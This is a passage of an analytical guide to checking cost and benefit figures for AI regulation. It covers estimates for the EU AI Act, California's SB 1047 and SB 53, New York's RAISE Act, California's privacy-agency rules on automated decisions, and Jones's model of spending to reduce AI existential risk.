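The figures changed again in the press. ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), a news story that the think tank reposted, converted the total to dollars, which is harmless if the reader notices the currency. Tech Monitor reported that AI investment would fall by €10.9 billion, but the Center's press release, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave that figure as the yearly cost of compliance by 2025.

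### The argument over scope

CEPS objected that Mueller had applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, when the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the midpoint of that range, 10 per cent, was arbitrary. He pointed out that the sectors the Act names as high-risk make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy.

His reply is weak because the Act regulates particular uses of AI within those sectors. CEPS noted that in education the draft covered systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not a system that plans the canteen menu. Even if 35 per cent were the right share, the cost in the table would be €11.0 billion, about a third of his headline figure.

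Mueller was right that 10 per cent was only an assumption, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real proportion. Mueller made a stronger case for a higher figure that December in *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), which argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would cover a wide range of ordinary software. Legislators later narrowed the definition. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, still expects high-risk uses to be a small minority, but he thinks the real burden will come from the Act's substantive demands rather than its paperwork, in which case counting the hours spent on forms will miss much of it.

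CEPS also objected that firms already did some of what the Act required, such as ensuring their systems were accurate. Mueller answered that this, if true, would undermine the need for the law. He had a point, because work that firms would have done anyway adds neither costs nor benefits. The Commission replied that it could not leave people's safety and rights to the good will of companies. That is a reason to bind the firms that would otherwise do less, and those firms account for both the added cost and the added protection.

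### Quality management and the Commission's omissions

The two sides also disagreed about the cost of quality management systems, which are a firm's documented procedures for checking its own products. Mueller warned in a press release that a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS answered that its study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up quality management from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. It guessed that Mueller had added the upper setup estimate to the yearly maintenance cost.

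Renda and colleagues had done that addition themselves. Their study's upper estimate for the first year is €401,450 for a company of 100 employees with no quality management in place. Mueller mistakenly applied that figure to a business of up to 50 employees, for which the study's upper estimate is €319,000.

The Commission overstated its case as well. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had quality management systems and so would face no additional costs. But Renda and colleagues estimated that a company of 100 employees would spend €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade an existing system and get one product approved. Mueller replied that the requirement would favour established companies over new ones. He suggested that the Commission reimburse firms if it believed they would bear no cost.

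ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* reports that Commission staff had left quality management out of the impact assessment because they thought it would be "misleading" to include a cost that most firms had already paid. In the same article, Mueller says that his figure took the cost into account. His explanation fits the €400,000 figure but not the €31 billion, because the study's other compliance costs already add up to that total.

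In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both the Commission and the Center for Data Innovation. They found that the Commission had used the CEPS study as its main source but excluded some categories of cost, which the Center had apparently missed. Readers therefore need to treat the study and the Commission's impact assessment as separate sources.

In defending its study, CEPS pointed readers to the compliance costs alone, which come to €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025 at 10 per cent coverage. That figure leaves out conformity assessment, the check a high-risk product must pass to show that it meets the requirements before it goes on sale. With conformity assessment included, the study's total for those years is €4.4 billion. This is a fairer figure to compare with Mueller's €31 billion, though it still excludes the cost of lawyers and delays.

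Mueller's press release mentions high-risk systems but omits the study's total for them, so he seems to have chosen among the available estimates. But this is weak evidence of concealment, because the study was public and he openly defended his choice. The Commission had also published the study whose costs it left out.

### A current figure: €3.3 billion a year

In March 2026 the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, called for changes to the AI Act. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) gives the association's estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written.

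Her footnote for the €3.3 billion leads to a DIGITALEUROPE executive brief, so the next step is to check whether the brief took the figure from the study by Renda and colleagues. Their upper estimate of the worldwide cost in 2025 was €3.3 billion, assuming 10 per cent coverage and some existing compliance. Their corresponding estimate for the EU was €726 million. If the €3.3 billion is their worldwide figure, it overstates the EU's cost by a factor of about four and a half. The match could also be a coincidence, and DIGITALEUROPE may have made its own calculation. Either way, the use of the present tense for a yearly cost needs explaining, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

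Bonefeld-Dahl's figures for small firms are easier to trace. She writes that a company of 50 workers with a high-risk product faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. She cites the CEPS study for the lower number, which is about the top of the study's range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of that size with no quality management. For the €600,000 she cites a German industry study, but in her footnote she describes half of that amount as an annual operating cost.

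She is referring to companies that make machines and medical devices, which she argues already follow the strictest safety rules in the world. These companies probably have quality management in place, and for companies that do, the study's range at 50 employees is €159,000 to €202,000.

Bonefeld-Dahl also warns that compliance could take up to 40 per cent of a small firm's profits and reduce AI investment by 20 per cent. Mueller's press release made nearly the same two claims in 2021. The 40 per cent figure then came from applying a €400,000 compliance cost to a business with €10 million in turnover. Bonefeld-Dahl offers some newer evidence, including a manufacturer that gave up on an AI safety camera after looking at the Act's requirements. Compliance totals leave out such losses, but we can't tell from one company's account how common they are.

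### A low estimate under the same test

Supporters of regulation can point to much smaller percentages. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, put the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the capital cost of building one. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months, and a second outside evaluation because the model failed the first, so its assumptions were not obviously slanted towards a low result.

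The percentage is small mainly because large models are expensive to build. A compliance bill of €1 million would be 1 per cent of the cost of a €100 million model, but 10 per cent for a €10 million one. The estimate covers evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not the revenue a developer loses when a launch is delayed. It also concerns a draft that changed before it became law, so it can't show that the Act as a whole is cheap. Nor does it contradict the 17 per cent figure, which is a share of a different total.

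The choice of base can change the estimate more than tenfold, even for the same kind of firm. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes an analysis in which a small or medium-sized company's compliance costs are about €4 million when calculated as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, but €301,200 under another method.

### Claims about American frontier-AI bills

In the debates over state bills on the most advanced models, people on both sides have often described costs in words rather than figures. This leaves less to trace, but a reader can still check which firms a bill covers and what those firms already do.

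California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A month earlier, OpenAI had written to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener responded that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied to any company doing business in the state. Anthropic had asked for changes in July. In August, after Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. Anyone who quotes Anthropic's July objections against the amended bill is quoting objections to an earlier version.

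Opponents also warned that the bill would hurt start-ups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have had no compliance costs. They might still have suffered if a large developer had stopped releasing models they build on. An estimate of this wider cost should show how many releases the bill would have prevented.

The claim about SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, that most needs testing is that compliance costs almost nothing. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly on the ground that it formalised practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. If so, the law adds little cost for those companies, but it also adds little safety. Their costs are also a poor guide to those of a newer developer that has to build these practices from nothing. The law's heaviest duties start at $500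 million in annual revenue. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with $10 billion.

Legislators' fiscal analyses mainly estimate what a bill would cost the government, so they can't settle a claim about its total cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a California bill on chatbots for children, an early version of which would have cost the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a standards board. Presenting that figure as the cost of the bill would leave out developers' costs.

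Actual spending under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, would be better evidence than any of these forecasts, but developers don't have to publish it. If a developer volunteers a figure, its baseline is the most important thing to check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the law required one, so a safety team's full budget would greatly overstate the cost SB 53 added. A reader can compare a developer's 2025 framework with the one it publishes under the law, which bans materially false statements about the framework. Added costs would probably come from new reports and new procedures for incidents.

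New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating substantial amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. A maximum fine isn't a compliance cost, since a company that complies doesn't pay it. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any cost quoted today is either a forecast or spending on preparation. Many developers covered by the Act must also comply with SB 53, so adding the full costs of both laws would count the shared work twice.

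A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws argues more broadly for restraint, on the grounds that the greatest cost of regulation is the products and productivity that never appear. It mentions projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent. That range is the possible gain from AI as a whole. Calculating the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act from it would require an estimate of how much of the gain each law prevents.

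### Whether automation will make compliance cheap

All these estimates assume that people do the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, argue that future AI systems will do much of it at low cost. These systems could run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose that legislators write "automatability triggers" into AI laws, so that a requirement takes effect only once AI tools can largely automate compliance with it. This would also help small firms, which have more trouble affording compliance.

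The CEPS study gives a rough idea of how far automation could reduce a cost estimate. If AI did 80 per cent of the 343 hours of listed tasks for free, the yearly cost of one system would fall from €29,277 to about €20,500, or from 17 to 12 per cent of its development cost. The largest remaining item would be the €12,800 for staff to supervise the system, which automation cannot remove if the law requires human supervision.

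The legal scholar Paul Ohm predicts that compliance costs will fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger. They also point out that costs have not fallen that far yet, so the forecast does not settle whether to regulate before they do. A supporter who counts the savings now should say when the automation tools will be ready and which tasks they will take over. An opponent who projects today's costs ten years ahead is assuming that automation will save nothing.

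## Checking a regulator's impact assessment

A reader who traces a figure to an official impact assessment still has to judge the assessment. California's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits are good to practise on because the first estimates, a hostile critique and the revised figures are all public. The California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed the rules in November 2024 and adopted a lighter version in July 2025.

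Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), a team of outside economists, estimated in the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (SRIA) that the first draft of the regulations would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. They put the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036.

### Which parts concern AI

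Two parts of the package concern AI. One lets consumers find out how a business uses automated systems to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire or lend to them, and in many cases lets them opt out. The other requires a written risk assessment before certain uses of personal data. In the first draft, those uses included training some AI models. The most expensive part of the package, an annual cybersecurity audit, applies whether or not a business uses AI.

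The table compares the costs of the first draft with those of the adopted version, which the California Privacy Protection Agency set out in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

| Part of the rules | First-year cost, first draft | Ten-year cost, adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2,051 million (59%) | $3,438 million (71%) |
| Risk assessments | $207 million (6%) | $621 million (13%) |
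| Automated decisions | $835 million (24%) | $448 million (9%) |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million (11%) | $328 million (7%) |

All the monetised benefits are avoided losses from seven kinds of cybercrime, such as email fraud and data breaches. Behnke and colleagues credited none of them to the automated-decision rules, so comparing the $66.3 billion in benefits with the cost of those rules credits the rules with benefits they do not produce. Most of the $3.5 billion cost is for security audits, so calling it the cost of regulating AI overstates that cost.

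### The firms counted

Behnke and colleagues counted 52,326 businesses, of which 24,667 earn more than $28 million a year. The rest are smaller firms in industries where a business might plausibly handle the data of 100,000 consumers or households. The team assumed that all of them do, and acknowledged that this probably overstates the number. If firms with fewer than five employees never handle that much data, the number of smaller firms falls from about 27,000 to 5,541. Counting more businesses raises the estimated cost of the rules, so the team is unlikely to have chosen this assumption to make them look cheap.

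The team also left out every firm with no physical presence in California, which lowered its cost estimate. It reasoned that state law concerns effects on California businesses. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) reply that tens of thousands of outside companies sell to Californians, and that including them could add several billion dollars to the estimated first-year cost. They also say that some of these companies may leave the California market, which would reduce choice for consumers there and perhaps raise prices.

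Genest and Williams are consultants who wrote their critique at the request of the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would pay for compliance. That is a reason to check their arithmetic, and the SRIA contains enough of the formulas to do it. They give no calculation for out-of-state firms, so "several billion" is a guess. But the SRIA does exclude those firms from its costs, and it makes no matching exclusion from its benefits. Behnke and colleagues start from all the losses that Californians reported to the FBI for the seven crimes and assume that every one falls on a business the rules cover.

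### Costs left out

The direct costs in the SRIA are almost entirely hours of work multiplied by hourly pay. Genest and Williams object that the pay excludes health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which together with overtime add 30 per cent or more, and they calculate that raising all the rates by 30 per cent would add over $1 billion. That overstates the effect of the omission, because about $2.4 billion of the first-year cost is based on in-house wages, and 30 per cent of that is about $0.7 billion. The remaining costs are for outside auditors, whose rates already include an allowance for downtime and profit. Genest and Williams think those rates look low too, but offer little evidence.

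The critique makes a better point about automated decisions. A business that lets people opt out has to answer the requests and keep staff who can make the decision without the system. Behnke and colleagues based their start-up cost only on a developer's time, at four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. They also allowed $125 million to $250 million a year for later years. The critique leaves this out when it describes the estimate as up-front programming. However, Behnke and colleagues set that allowance at 15 to 30 per cent of the start-up cost without estimating how many people would opt out.

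The largest alleged omission is lost innovation. A comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency says the SRIA fails to capture lost AI opportunities. Genest and Williams take a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent, convert it to $400 billion a year for California by 2036, and warn that stifling "even a small fraction" of automated decision-making could cost tens of billions. A loss of $20 billion would be 5 per cent of the entire projected gain from AI, and they don't show how a notice and an opt-out would cause it. They also write that the SRIA fails to address innovation, although state law requires it to. The SRIA does have a section on innovation, but it is less than a page long.

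### The baseline

Behnke and colleagues assume that every business already obeys existing law, and count only the work that the new rules add. This matters most for risk assessments. They acknowledge that a complete assessment usually takes several employees months of work. But they argue that laws against unfair business practices already require firms to weigh the benefits of using personal data against the harm, so the new rules add only the work of organising and recording the results. After talking to people in the industry, they estimate that this takes 120 hours, or $6,768 per firm at $56.40 an hour.

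The approach is sound in principle, but it relies on a generous reading of the older laws. A firm may have a general duty not to treat customers unfairly and still never have written anything like a risk assessment. If most firms have not, their actual spending after the rules take effect will be far above $6,768. The SRIA figure could still be a correct estimate of the cost of the legal duties the new rules add, but it is a poor guide for a business owner setting a budget.

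The cybercrime baseline has a different weakness. Behnke and colleagues projected losses from the 2016 to 2023 trend. Genest and Williams point out that this period begins before the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act took effect, so part of the trend predates laws that the baseline should include. The projection also assumes that businesses would not spend more on security even as their losses rose sharply.

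### Whether costs and benefits assume the same behaviour

A reader can check whether an assessment's costs and benefits assume the same actions by firms by listing what firms must do for the benefits to occur, then looking for each item among the costs.

An audit can prevent a crime only after someone fixes the weaknesses it finds. Behnke and colleagues expect such fixes, and quote an industry source who told them that an audit finding "will often drive considerable investment". Their cost estimate includes the hours spent on the audit but not this investment.

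Risk assessments have the same problem. The first draft barred a business from using personal data where the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Behnke and colleagues assigned no cost to the projects that firms would have to stop, reasoning that such projects are already illegal and every firm obeys the law. Yet they also expected the assessments to make firms handle data more safely and to reduce crime by a large amount. Genest and Williams ask why the agency would propose a rule that changes almost nothing, and how such a rule could save so much money.

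The agency could answer that some firms break the existing law and the new rules would make them comply. But then their compliance adds costs as well as benefits, as in the dispute over the EU's AI Act.

The cost and benefit estimates also use different numbers of firms. Behnke and colleagues did not know how many businesses would need a risk assessment, so for the costs they averaged three scenarios, giving about 30,500 firms. For the benefits they used all 52,326. The difference matters because risk assessments add so much to the estimated benefit. By the team's figures, audits alone would avoid about $32 billion of losses in 2036. Adding risk assessments, which make up 6 per cent of the first-year cost, roughly doubles the benefit to $66.3 billion.

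Even the estimated effect of the rules on crime depends on an assumption that contradicts the cost estimate. Behnke and colleagues assumed a 12.6 per cent reduction in losses, based on an IBM survey. In that survey, data breaches cost 12.6 per cent more than average at organisations with a high level of noncompliance with existing rules. If every firm already complies, as the cost estimate assumes, none of them has this extra cost to save. The survey also compares different organisations, so it can't show what would happen to one that started doing audits.

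The academic support is also thin. When Behnke and colleagues introduce a 2022 study by Slapnicar and others, they report that better cybersecurity audits were associated with more mature risk management. Genest and Williams write that the same study found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks. If Genest and Williams are right, that passage omits a finding that bears directly on the benefits. This may be an oversight in a review of 59 works, but readers should ask about such omissions because the team had access to the study.

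### The growth-rate error

The critique's most serious charge concerns how Behnke and colleagues calculated the yearly growth rate for each type of cybercrime, which they used to project losses. They divided the total percentage increase between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, which they counted as eight, and then compounded the result over future years. Losses from corporate data breaches, for example, had risen by about 529 per cent, which gave a rate of 66.11 per cent a year.

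A rate found by dividing total growth by the number of years should not be compounded, because the division ignores growth on earlier growth. The quickest test is to compound the rate over the years it came from. An increase of 529 per cent means that losses in 2023 were about 6.3 times their 2016 level. Compounding 66.11 per cent over those seven years would make them 35 times as large. The rate that gives 6.3 is 30.04 per cent, the figure in the critique.

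Over the 13 years from 2023 to 2036 the difference becomes enormous:

| How data-breach losses grow after 2023 | Losses in 2036, as a multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|
| By the same dollar amount each year as in 2016–2023 | about 2.6 |
| By 30.04% a year, compounded | about 30 |
| By 66.11% a year, compounded (SRIA) | about 733 |

The same mistake gave email fraud a growth rate of 44.77 per cent in the SRIA instead of the correct 24.29 per cent. Genest and Williams recalculated the losses for all seven crimes and got a baseline total of $9.2 billion in 2036, compared with $105.2 billion in the SRIA. Their rates follow from the SRIA's own formula, so they are right about the error regardless of who paid them. They also corrected the number of years from eight to seven, even though this raises the growth rate and so helps the agency.

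To convert losses into benefits, Behnke and colleagues multiplied the reported losses by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20 per cent of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. They then took 12.6 per cent of the result. The benefit is therefore 63 per cent of reported losses, so losses of $105.2 billion give a benefit of $66.3 billion, and the corrected losses of $9.2 billion give $5.8 billion. Genest and Williams give a benefit of $6.7 billion, which doesn't match their own baseline. This is probably a mistake, since the discrepancy hurts their client's case.

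The rules still show a net benefit if only the growth rate is corrected. Working backwards from $5.8 billion at the corrected rates gives total benefits of roughly $23 billion to $26 billion over ten years, before discounting. That is far below the SRIA's $186 billion but well above the first draft's ten-year cost of $9.7 billion. The result then depends on the other two assumptions. Ransomware made up only about 1 per cent of the losses in 2023, according to Genest and Williams, and victims may be more likely to report large losses than small ones. If the reported losses were all the losses, the ten-year benefit would be about $5 billion, which is less than the first draft's cost.

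Readers can catch an error of this size without checking the formula by comparing the result with something familiar. With unreported crime included, the SRIA's baseline implies losses of more than $500 billion a year by 2036. Genest and Williams note that this is about the size of California's whole business and professional services sector.

### The Department of Finance's letter

California law lets the state's Department of Finance comment on each SRIA. In a September 2024 letter, the California Department of Finance (2024) wrote that it "generally concurs with the methodology", with some exceptions. It did not mention the growth rate.

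The department's economists did notice that some of the results looked strange. They asked for an explanation of the SRIA's projection that investment in California would first fall by 5.5 per cent, which the SRIA called small, and then end up nearly 36 per cent above the baseline in 2036. They also noted that a $6 billion rise in state revenue would be 2 to 3 per cent of the total. The SRIA gave 0.3 per cent, which would imply that the state collected about $2 trillion a year. They also questioned why the ratio of the state's economic output to its tax revenue would jump from about 10 to 46.

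The investment figure resulted from the growth-rate error. Behnke and colleagues explain that savings from reduced cybercrime drive the recovery in investment, so overstating the savings also overstates the recovery. The department questioned the investment figure but did not trace it to the error, which a consultant working for an interested party found six weeks later. An official reviewer's general approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reworked the calculations.

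### The agency's revised figures

The California Privacy Protection Agency's final estimate of the ten-year cost was $4.8 billion, half its earlier estimate of $9.7 billion. Much of the drop came from real changes to the rules. The agency phased the audits in over three years, cut the work they require by an estimated 25 per cent, and limited the automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. It now expected the automated-decision rules to cover 5,233 firms.

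But part of the saving came from a new baseline. The SRIA had assumed that an audit takes 30 per cent fewer hours at firms that already use a recognised security framework, and that only 10 per cent of firms in the lowest revenue band do so. The agency now reasoned that all businesses should be using a framework because existing law requires reasonable security, so it applied the 30 per cent reduction to every firm. In the SRIA's formula, this cuts the estimated cost of audits by about 26 per cent, which accounts for roughly $1.2 billion of the $4.9 billion fall, although businesses would have to do just as much work as before. The agency disclosed the change and explained it, but did not lower its estimate of the benefits, which should be smaller if firms' security is already that good.

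The estimated benefits instead rose, from $186 billion to $282 billion over ten years, and from $66.3 billion to $111 billion in the tenth year. The agency attributes this to the continuing effect of the rules once they are fully in force. A simpler explanation is that the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 in the SRIA to 2028–2037 in the final estimate. One more year of growth at the SRIA's rates for its two main crimes would raise $66.3 billion to between $96 billion and $110 billion. Most of the increase seems to come from dropping a small year at the start and adding a much larger one at the end, which now accounts for 39 per cent of the total.

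These figures also show that the agency did not adopt the correction to the growth rate, since the corrected rates would put the tenth-year benefit below $10 billion. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2025) repeated its concerns about the SRIA in its formal comment that February. The agency doesn't discuss the growth formula in its account of what it changed in the estimate. Its answers to comments on the first draft are in Appendix A to the final statement, which a reader should check for its reasons before accusing it of ignoring the point. The original mistake looks innocent, because Behnke and colleagues printed the formula for anyone to check. It would be harder to excuse the agency's staff if they understood the objection and kept the figures without answering it.

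### Alternatives from an earlier draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, gives these ten-year totals for the adopted rules and the two alternatives that the agency considered:

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Less stringent | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Adopted rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| More stringent | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

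The adopted rules appear to cost less and prevent more crime than either alternative. But it is odd that a less stringent option would cost 60 per cent more than the rules it is supposed to relax, or that a stricter one would prevent so much less crime.

Although the agency does not say so outright, the most likely explanation for the table is that it updated the middle row and left the others as they were. The stricter option's $186 billion benefit is the same figure the SRIA gave for the first draft. The form also describes the less stringent option as one that drops the profiling of consumers for advertising, which the agency had by then removed from the adopted rules too. In the SRIA, the less stringent option cost 31 per cent less than the proposal, as one would expect. The economic section of the final statement describes new estimates only for the adopted rules.

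Comparing all three options on the same first-draft basis changes the result considerably. The table below shows net benefits over ten years. The last column reduces every benefit in the proportion the corrected growth rates imply, so its figures are rough.

| Option | As published in 2025 | All from the first draft | First draft, growth corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less stringent | +$52 billion | +$52 billion | about zero |
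| Proposed or adopted rules | +$277 billion | +$176 billion | about +$15 billion |
| More stringent | +$166 billion | +$166 billion | about +$5 billion |

The agency's choice still ranks first in every column, but its lead over the stricter option falls from $111 billion to about $10 billion, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the benefits. Supporters of stronger rules could fairly complain that the published table made their option look much worse than it was. The documents contain no evidence that the agency intended this. The form has a box for each option, and someone may have just copied the old numbers into two of them.

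### Quoting the job losses without the gains

The SRIA also contains job figures that either side can quote selectively. Behnke and colleagues projected that California would have 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year than without the rules. The California Department of Finance reports that the projected losses reach 126,000 in 2030 but become a gain of 241,000 by 2036. An opponent can accurately say that the state's own economists expect the rules to destroy 98,000 jobs while omitting the larger gain in the same projection. A supporter can cite the 358,000 jobs created in 2037 from the California Privacy Protection Agency's final form while omitting the 92,000 eliminated in 2028, which the form also lists.

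Opponents can reasonably distrust the gains, which depend on the same inflated savings from cybercrime, but those who rely on this reason have to state it. Genest and Williams did so by reporting both the losses and the gains and then arguing that the gains were unlikely.

### Re-estimating the hours with language models

Most of the SRIA's costs depend on guesses about how long a task takes, and an outsider can make their own. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, asked AI language models to estimate the time needed for California's risk assessments. Their estimates ranged from 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official estimate of 120.

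At the SRIA's hourly rate, AEI's estimate of the hours required would raise the cost per firm from $6,768 to between $22,560 and $32,712. The first-year cost of the whole package would rise by about $480 million to $790 million, or 14 to 23 per cent. Even if AEI is right, the total cost would rise by a much smaller percentage than the hours.

The AEI and SRIA estimates may also cover different work. The 120 hours cover only the record-keeping that the new rules add to existing duties. The range of 400 to 580 hours is ten to fourteen weeks of full-time work for one person, close to how Behnke and colleagues describe a complete assessment. Unless the models were told to subtract what older laws already require, their answers don't contradict the official figure.

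AEI applied the same method to a federal proposal of September 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report regularly to the Commerce Department. The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. Any rival estimate has to be compared with the official figure on the same basis, either per company or in total. If 15 companies had to report, for instance, the official burden would be about 333 hours each, so an estimate of 1,000 hours per company would be three times as high, despite being smaller than 5,000.

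The think tank also tried the method on AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing. Bills don't require an SRIA, so there was no official estimate of what businesses would pay. A quick outside estimate is most useful in such cases, but readers also have the least to check it against.

The method's weakness is that a language model has not timed anyone doing the work. It produces a plausible number from its training text, which may include law firms' marketing and trade associations' complaints. Agreement among several models is not independent confirmation, since they learned from much of the same material. The official figures are only somewhat better. Behnke and colleagues took the 120 hours from conversations with unnamed people in the industry and based the hours for automated decisions on their own understanding of the rules.

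Anyone can also reword the prompt fifty times in an afternoon and publish only the answer that suits them. A reader should therefore expect to see the exact prompts, the number of runs, all the answers, and the results of the same prompts on an older rule whose actual compliance hours have been measured.

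## Checking benefits that are hard to count

The costs of an AI safety measure usually come early, and firms can price them. Its main benefit may be a slightly smaller chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the measure works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. An opponent can therefore omit the benefit from an estimate, and a supporter can assign it almost any value.

### How large the benefit would have to be

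For a measure meant to prevent a disaster, the break-even calculation is:

required yearly reduction in probability = yearly cost ÷ loss avoided

Suppose a programme of safety tests costs $200 million a year, and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The tests pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, they need to cut it by only 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

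Someone still has to judge whether the tests can cut the risk by that much, and it helps to compare the required cut with the total risk. If the yearly chance of the loss is 0.1 per cent without the tests, a cut of 0.02 percentage points would remove a fifth of the risk. If the chance is only 0.01 per cent, the tests can't be worth their cost at a $1 trillion loss, because they would have to remove twice as much risk as there is. Forecasters often give the chance over a decade, so a reader has to convert it to a yearly figure first. The same comparison can also reveal double counting. If ten measures each need a cut of 0.02 points, they need a total cut of 0.2 points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 0.1 per cent a year.

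The formula also assumes that the cost and the loss fall in the same year. Suppose instead that developers spend $200 million now to reduce the chance of a disaster 20 years away. The discount rate then matters as well. This table gives the net benefit in millions of dollars:

| Loss | Cut in probability | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.01 points | −133 | −145 | −174 |
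| $1 trillion | 0.05 points | +136 | +77 | −71 |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 points | +473 | +354 | +58 |
| $10 trillion | 0.05 points | +3,165 | +2,568 | +1,092 |

For the same spending, an opponent can report a loss of $174 million and a supporter can report a gain of $3.2 billion. A reader who sees the whole table can find the cell each of them used and ask for the evidence behind its three inputs. In the second row, changing only the discount rate turns a gain into a loss. Eight of the 12 cells are positive, but that doesn't show the spending is worthwhile, because whoever draws up the table chooses the rows.

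### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to estimate what an entire country should spend. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). His main estimate counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on the welfare of future generations.

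In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. If the person spends x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending works. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and φ at half, and he sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. He puts this level at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

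He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so he let the share of removable risk eliminated by spending a year's GDP range from 0 to 99 per cent.

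### A problem with the units

The results in Jones's March 2025 draft fail a simple break-even check. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the model, that lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The supposedly best level of spending therefore costs about four times as much as the benefit is worth. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000.

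The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but his model measures income per decade, so the matching figure is 18 decades. In his main case, correcting this has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The 15.8 per cent is then the right answer for a risk of 10 per cent, and the 8.3 per cent for a risk of 5 per cent. For the 1 per cent risk he assumes, the best spending is zero.

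This looks like an honest mistake, since Jones printed every formula and parameter needed to find it. There is still a case for spending after the correction. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk over the next decade is that high, the corrected model still gives a very large budget. But the draft's claim that even a 1 per cent risk justifies large spending no longer holds under his other main assumptions.

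The abstract of Jones's book chapter repeats that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered. Before quoting that figure, a reader should multiply out the yearly spending and compare it with the value of the risk removed. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number.

### Whether this method can justify anything

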